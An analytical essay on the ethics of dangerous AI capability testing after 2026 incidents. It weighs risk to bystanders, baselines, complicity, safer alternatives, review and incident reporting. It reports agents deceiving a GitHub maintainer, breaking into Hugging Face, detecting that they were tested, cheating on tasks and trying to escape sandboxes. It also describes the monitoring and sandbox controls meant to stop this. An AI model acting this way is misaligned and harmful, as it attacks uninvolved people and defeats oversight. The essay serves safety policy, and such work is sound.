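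By this standard, AISI's test could be defensible even to the GitHub maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. He probably benefits when somebody checks AI models for dangerous behaviour, since criminals may use those models against his project. But he can reasonably ask for a fair share of the benefit. Testing would be much easier to defend if testers warned their victims promptly and paid for the damage than if an intrusion went unnoticed for seven months, as one of Anthropic's did.

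The baseline risk does matter, because people have more to gain from testing when it is higher. But this is a reason to run a test only if the test is useful.

Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk, but that spelling it out leads to "notorious puzzles". The right therefore requires testers to justify themselves to the people they endanger, without setting a maximum level of risk.

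Research ethics protects bystanders less than it protects the people a researcher studies. US federal rules generally require consent from human subjects, who are roughly the living people a researcher collects information about by interacting with them or using their private data. If an AI agent accidentally attacks a stranger's computer, the stranger may not count as a subject, and an ethics board may never consider the risk.

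In 2017, an ethics panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health advised against deliberately infecting volunteers with the Zika virus for the time being. The volunteers could agree to the risk, but they might pass the virus to bystanders, such as a sexual partner or, through a pregnant partner, a fetus. Zika had already spread widely through the Americas, but the panel did not consider that sufficient justification.

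A tester can hardly ask bystanders for consent, because nobody knows beforehand whom an escaped agent will attack. The tester also can't assume that bystanders consent merely by living in a world full of AI. Sumner and Gilmour similarly argue that medical radiation is a poor comparison for radioactive pollution, because the patient is supposed to benefit from the scan. A company that pays to use Mythos 5 likewise accepts some risk in return for the model's help, but the GitHub maintainer had not agreed to any such exchange.

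### When the system should never have been deployed

If critics believe that a company should never have released a model, telling them that a test adds only 1% to the danger of the release will not persuade them, because they object to the release itself. Whether the comparison is still a fair defence depends on who makes it.

The developer has a weaker case for running the test because it created the existing risk and can usually still reduce it. Similarly, a landlord who has left dangerous wiring in a block of flats cannot justify trying out an experimental heater there by saying that the building may well burn down anyway, because he ought to repair the wiring.

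A developer that justifies a risky test by pointing to the risk from its own released model should compare the test's added risk with the risk that would remain if it behaved responsibly. Suppose the model leads to five expected break-ins a year, but a better filter would reduce this to one. A test that adds 0.1 expected break-ins would add 2% to the current risk, but 10% to the risk with the better filter. The 10% figure is fairer because the developer is responsible for the four break-ins the filter would prevent. If critics are right that the developer should withdraw the model altogether, the fair baseline is zero break-ins from that model.

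Things are different if the company has already published the model's weights. It can no longer withdraw them, so even a company that was wrong to publish may now do some good by testing the model and warning people. The best justification for such a test is the company's duty to limit the damage it has done. That duty would also give the company good reason to pay for a secure test and to compensate anyone the test harms.

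A developer may also cite the risk from its competitors' models, which it did not create and cannot withdraw. This is a better argument, but only if the developer leaves its own models out of the total. The developer also has to consider whether its releases encourage competitors, since each release can become part of the baseline that the next company cites.

An outside tester can reply to the critics, as ARC's defenders did in 2023, that the release will happen or has happened whatever the tester does. The tester can still agree that the release was wrong. A fire crew may speed through a town, at some risk to pedestrians, to reach a fire that someone else negligently started. Refusing to go would not undo the negligence. Similarly, if the tester refuses to test a public model, the model stays public and people know less about it.

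The critics may answer that the tester is complicit. An outside test can make a reckless release look responsible, and the developer may use the tester's advice to improve a product the critics want to stop. The tester may also depend on the developer for access and be reluctant to offend it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, had to work within dates OpenAI set.

Parfit holds that when people together harm someone, the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If the company would release the model with or without a test, the company alone is that group. Including the tester would be as arbitrary as including a passer-by, since the company could have prevented the harm by itself. But if the company cannot release the model without the tester's report, the tester could have prevented the harm by refusing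 to provide it, and so shares responsibility.

The case is harder when several testing firms are willing to write the report. Each can truthfully say that its refusal would change nothing, because another firm would take the job. But if they all refused, the release would not go ahead. Parfit allows that people in such a position can act wrongly together even though each did the best they could, given what the others did. The firms could avoid this by agreeing on conditions that a developer must meet before any of them will work with it.

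Some people would say that a tester who lends its reputation to a wrongful release is complicit even if its involvement changes nothing. A tester can partly answer this objection by keeping the freedom to publish bad results and by saying plainly that a test is not an endorsement. The objection is weakest when the developer does not need the test. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 when anyone could already download the model, so the release cannot have depended on the assessment.

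But a tester who is not to blame for a model's release is still responsible for the test. AISI was running the agent that targeted the maintainer on GitHub, so it would have had to justify that run to him even if Anthropic had been wrong to give anyone access to Mythos 5.

### What the share is useful for

The share of risk that comes from tests can help people decide where to look for improvements. If tests cause one break-in for every 200 caused by public use, a government with a few inspectors should probably send most of them to examine public products.

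A risk that makes up a small share of the total can still be worth fixing first if it is cheap to remove. Suppose a new filter would cost $1 million and prevent 20 break-ins, while a better sandbox for the tests would cost $10,000 and prevent one. The filter costs $50,000 per break-in prevented and the sandbox $10,000, so the sandbox is the better first purchase even though tests cause only a small part of the total harm.

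Comparisons like this sometimes count against a safety measure. Sumner and Gilmour quote a complaint that a treatment plant at Sellafield had cost £500 million to prevent two theoretical deaths a year, and that the money could have done more good elsewhere. If the plant ran for 25 years, each death prevented would cost £10 million. They reply that the money saved would probably not have gone to better schemes. That is a good reply to a company that would keep the savings, but not to a regulator who can move money within a fixed budget.

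Calculating the test's share of the total risk can also reveal inconsistent rules. Suppose a regulator forbids a test because an unfiltered model would have internet access, but lets a thousand companies use the same model in the same way. The regulator may have a good reason, such as the test telling the model to attack when the companies do not. Without such a reason, the two rules conflict, and the regulator could fix this by either allowing the test or restricting the companies.

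A developer, too, is inconsistent if it tells customers that serious misuse of its model is extremely rare but defends a risky test by saying that misuse is so common that the test will hardly add to it.

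## What a test must achieve, and whether a safer one would do

Even if a tester shows that a test adds little to the baseline risk, there may be no good reason to run it, either because nobody would act on the result or because a safer test would be nearly as informative. METR's standard requires a benefit in proportion to the risk, but it does not mention safer alternatives.

### What the information is worth

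For a test that either reveals a danger or misses it, the value of the information is:

V = chance that the model is dangerous × chance that the test shows it × harm avoided because someone acts − expected cost of false alarms

As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, in which case it will do 100 units of harm. The baseline is therefore 5 units. An institute could run an open test, in which the agent has internet access, or an isolated one with no outside connection. The open test has a 60% chance of revealing the danger. The isolated test has only a 50% chance, because the agent has fewer tools. Either way, a warning would allow people to prevent half the harm. Ignoring false alarms, the results are:

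| | Open test | Isolated test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the information | 5% × 60% × 50 = 1.5 | 5% × 50% × 50 = 1.25 |
| Added risk | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Net benefit | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Added risk as a share of the baseline | 10% | 0.2% |

Both tests add much less risk than the baseline, and both do more good than harm. A tester who stopped there could choose the open test, although the isolated one is better, because comparing each test with the baseline doesn't show which one to run.

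The open test's better detection is worth 0.25 units, but its extra risk is 0.49 units. To be the better choice, its chance of detection would have to be about 20 percentage points higher than the isolated test's, instead of 10. If isolation reduced the chance of detection to 30%, for example, the isolated test's net benefit would be only 0.74 units, and the institute should run the open one. Testers can roughly estimate the gap in detection by trying both versions on an older model whose abilities they already know.

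The formula leaves out false reassurance. If each miss caused 10 extra units of harm, the open test would lose 0.2 units and the isolated test 0.25. This difference favours the open test but is too small to change the ranking here.

### Results that nobody acts on

The example assumes that somebody always acts on a warning. If people acted on only one warning in five, the open test's information would be worth 0.3 units, less than the 0.5 units of risk the test adds. OpenAI missed early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that warnings can go unheeded.

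Before a test, the tester can write down what people would do after each possible result. If they would make the same decision whatever the result, the test has almost no value, except as practice or as a step towards a better test.

A company can still respond to a test of a released model by strengthening the safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, as long as the weights are private. Once the weights are public, the main benefit of testing is that defenders can prepare. Tests of closed models also help them do this. AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so testing a new closed model may give defenders several months' notice of what anyone will be able to download.

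That may be long enough to do something useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central British government service has helped cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. But defenders need to know what to fix, and they can't learn that from a score on a hacking test alone.

Each repeat of a test usually adds less information. If earlier tests have convinced everyone that a public model can break into a network, another is worth running only if it answers a new question, such as whether a new filter works. Stopping a test early also reduces the added risk. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough.

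False alarms also reduce the value of a test. Suppose 2% of mild models would look dangerous, and holding one back would deprive people of 10 units of benefit. If there is a 95% chance that the model is mild, the expected loss is 95% × 2% × 10, or 0.19 units. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* says it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to others. A model that defeats a simulated company with no security staff might fail against a real company.

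Cheating also causes false alarms, because an agent that steals the answer appears to have solved the problem. According to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), METR found that at least one in six successes by leading models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. An agent that cheats may still be dangerous, but for a reason other than the skill the test was meant to measure.

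### Rules that compare a test with its alternatives

Medical ethics committees already have a method for judging whether a study exposes people to unnecessary risk, the net risks test, which the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed in 2007. A committee considers each procedure in a study separately and reduces its risks as far as sound research allows. It then compares the procedure's risks and possible benefits for the patient with those of the alternatives. If the patient would do better with an alternative, the procedure carries a net risk. The committee can approve it only if that risk is not excessive and the knowledge gained justifies it.

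Suppose a trial gives patients a promising drug and also takes a sample of their spinal fluid purely for research. Patients could have the drug without giving the sample, so the drug's benefit does not justify the risk of taking the sample, which needs its own justification.

An unsuspecting company gains nothing directly from an agent's attack, so any risk to it from a hacking test is a net risk. Examining each part of the test separately also shows which risks are avoidable. AISI needed to switch off the misuse filters in its July test, but a stored copy of the tools that agents needed could probably have done most of what the open internet connection was for. The value of the whole test does not justify the open connection if the test would have worked nearly as well without it.

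US reviews of dangerous pathogen research had a similar rule. Under a 2017 framework, the health department could fund work expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen only if, among other conditions, no feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.

Read literally, this rule would not forbid the open test in the example, because the isolated test is slightly less effective. The open test also meets the framework's separate condition that the benefits must justify the risks. A better rule for AI tests would require the extra information to be worth the extra risk. Otherwise, a tester could defend almost any danger by showing that it made the result a little more accurate.

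US policy on pathogens has been unsettled since May 2025. A newer policy was due to replace the 2017 framework on 6 May, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the newer policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the office had done so, and the office missed the deadline. The condition about safer methods is still a useful model for AI testers, but they should not cite it as settled US policy.

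### What testers changed after the 2026 incidents

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all changed their testing after their agents attacked outsiders, and several of the changes require testers to justify a risk they used to take by default. AISI now says that internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default". All its evaluations except the simulated networks for hacking already had fine-grained network controls.

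AISI also paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. AISI wants test designers to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get.

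Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

- Run hacking tests without internet access by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and check this before every evaluation.
- Before the test, have the model look for holes in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
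- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the model goes out of bounds.

Most of these would be a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent. Even the wording of the prompt matters. Anthropic tells partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence becomes false if somebody misconfigures the network. In July, that false statement may have led models to doubt that they had reached real systems.

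The attempted escape is a dangerous test, but the second sandbox makes it much safer than discovering a hole during a full evaluation. Anthropic applies the same practices to its own tests. These practices do not cover selected customers who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Anthropic was preparing separate guidance for those customers in August.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on monitoring. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) requires a monitor to read the model's written reasoning in all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

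OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate probably benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring while investigating the attack. An AI agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly 150 every half hour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs and then alerts a person. OpenAI says it eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe cases too.

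US agencies have since published guidance for the whole industry. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices from 16 October, including an approved list of network destinations and rules for shutting down when a monitor fails. Testers should also plant "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. The practices are voluntary, so they will help least with careless testers.

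### What a safer test may miss

Isolation can make a test less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access. An agent may also recognise the sandbox, and AISI notes that it may then no longer act as it would in ordinary use. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw worked out which organisation was running it, who its operator was, and that it was in a test.

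An open connection doesn't solve this problem, though. Mythos 5 had real internet access in AISI's July test and still found reasons to believe that the maintainer it was deceiving was fake. AISI therefore exposed outsiders to a real attack without being sure that the model was behaving as it would outside a test.

Testers can also recover some of the lost realism without involving outsiders. They can copy software libraries into the sandbox, build replicas of websites, or use another AI system to simulate the internet's responses, as AISI did in its replays.

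Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating had earned rewards or could have. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. Another AI model made up the result of every action, so no real company could be attacked. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the same tests. The experiment carries its own risk, because someone could steal the misaligned model, but it gave Anthropic evidence about a cause of dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone to it.

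An AI model used to simulate the internet may invent websites that contradict each other, which would show the agents that they are in a test. Real software is more convincing, but the service that supplies it can give agents a way out of the test environment, as OpenAI's package store did. Such a service needs nearly as much protection as an internet connection, even if the agents only use it to download files.

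One sensible compromise is to start with the safest version of the test. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes Ava Callegari's proposal to begin with simulated networks and artificial targets, then move to closely monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Agents would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval.

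The early stages help even when they find nothing. In the invented example, a clean result from the isolated test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 2.6%. If the isolated test finds the danger, the institute may not need the open one. If a question requires a live company, the institute can ask one to volunteer, as businesses do when they hire people to break into their networks. The test would be slightly less realistic because the volunteer could prepare for it, but no company would be attacked without its consent.

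### Who should decide

The people who run a test are badly placed to decide alone whether a safer one would do. They want the result, they may need it quickly, and outsiders bear much of the risk. Under the voluntary US practices, organisations should start or resume evaluations only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Leaders have the authority to stop a test, but they may also be under pressure to release the model.

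The practices also recommend that outside auditors assess the controls. But an outside tester is not necessarily an independent reviewer of its own test. AISI and Irregular were both outside testers, and both ran tests in which agents attacked strangers. Someone other than the tester should review the plan, ideally with a safer version of the test to compare it with and the power to reject it. Hospital ethics committees have that power, but the committee that advised METR's team did not.

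So far, most independent review of these incidents has happened afterwards. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and that outside advisers were helping. METR wants investigators to have much more access than it received there. According to The Decoder, this would include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a shorter one may have to come first.

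Money and confidentiality make it harder for outside evaluators to be independent. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, describes pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to bring outside evaluators into their companies. It was unclear who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. OpenAI had just fired three employees, two of whom said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

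AI companies also need to review the tests that others run on their models. Paubox, an email security firm, reports that OpenAI will re-examine both how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and when a test must stop.

### Who should be told

When an agent attacks people, they need to know quickly so they can change passwords and look for damage. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. Testers can't rely on victims to come forward, because some of the companies in Anthropic's incidents hadn't noticed anything.

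Other testers and their clients need to know too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate accident in a test with Irregular, in which a fictional target again had the name of a real website. Irregular traced the accidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. The article argues that clients should have a right to be told later if their tests used a faulty set-up, which requires testers to record how they configured each run. A client who learned of the fault could then ask whether the results were still valid.

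Reports of accidents would also improve estimates of the risk that tests add. Serious accidents are rare, so reports of near misses, such as an agent escaping one sandbox but stopping at the next, are especially useful. But companies have little reason to publish them. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who says companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that stay within their own systems. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report had by May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

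CNAS, a Washington think tank, wants reporting to be mandatory and to cover internal models. It points to the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June, before the summer's attacks became public. Britain is considering rules on serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objects that the duty might apply to the victims and not the AI companies. Attacks that victims don't notice would then go unreported.

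Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow them down or shut them off. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that companies would also have to tell the government about incidents and failures.

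The reporting duty appears not to cover structured testing. Some exception is reasonable, because testers often provoke bad behaviour in simulations, and reports of it could make the serious cases hard to find. But the summer's attacks all happened during tests, so the exception should end as soon as an agent reaches someone outside the test.

The bill might also miss some of those attacks because of who it covers. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it applies to companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never available to outside users, and an institute such as AISI does not earn that kind of revenue.

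The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both parties support kill switches and mandatory incident reporting, but describes these measures as possible work for the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, when any bill the current one has not passed will lapse.
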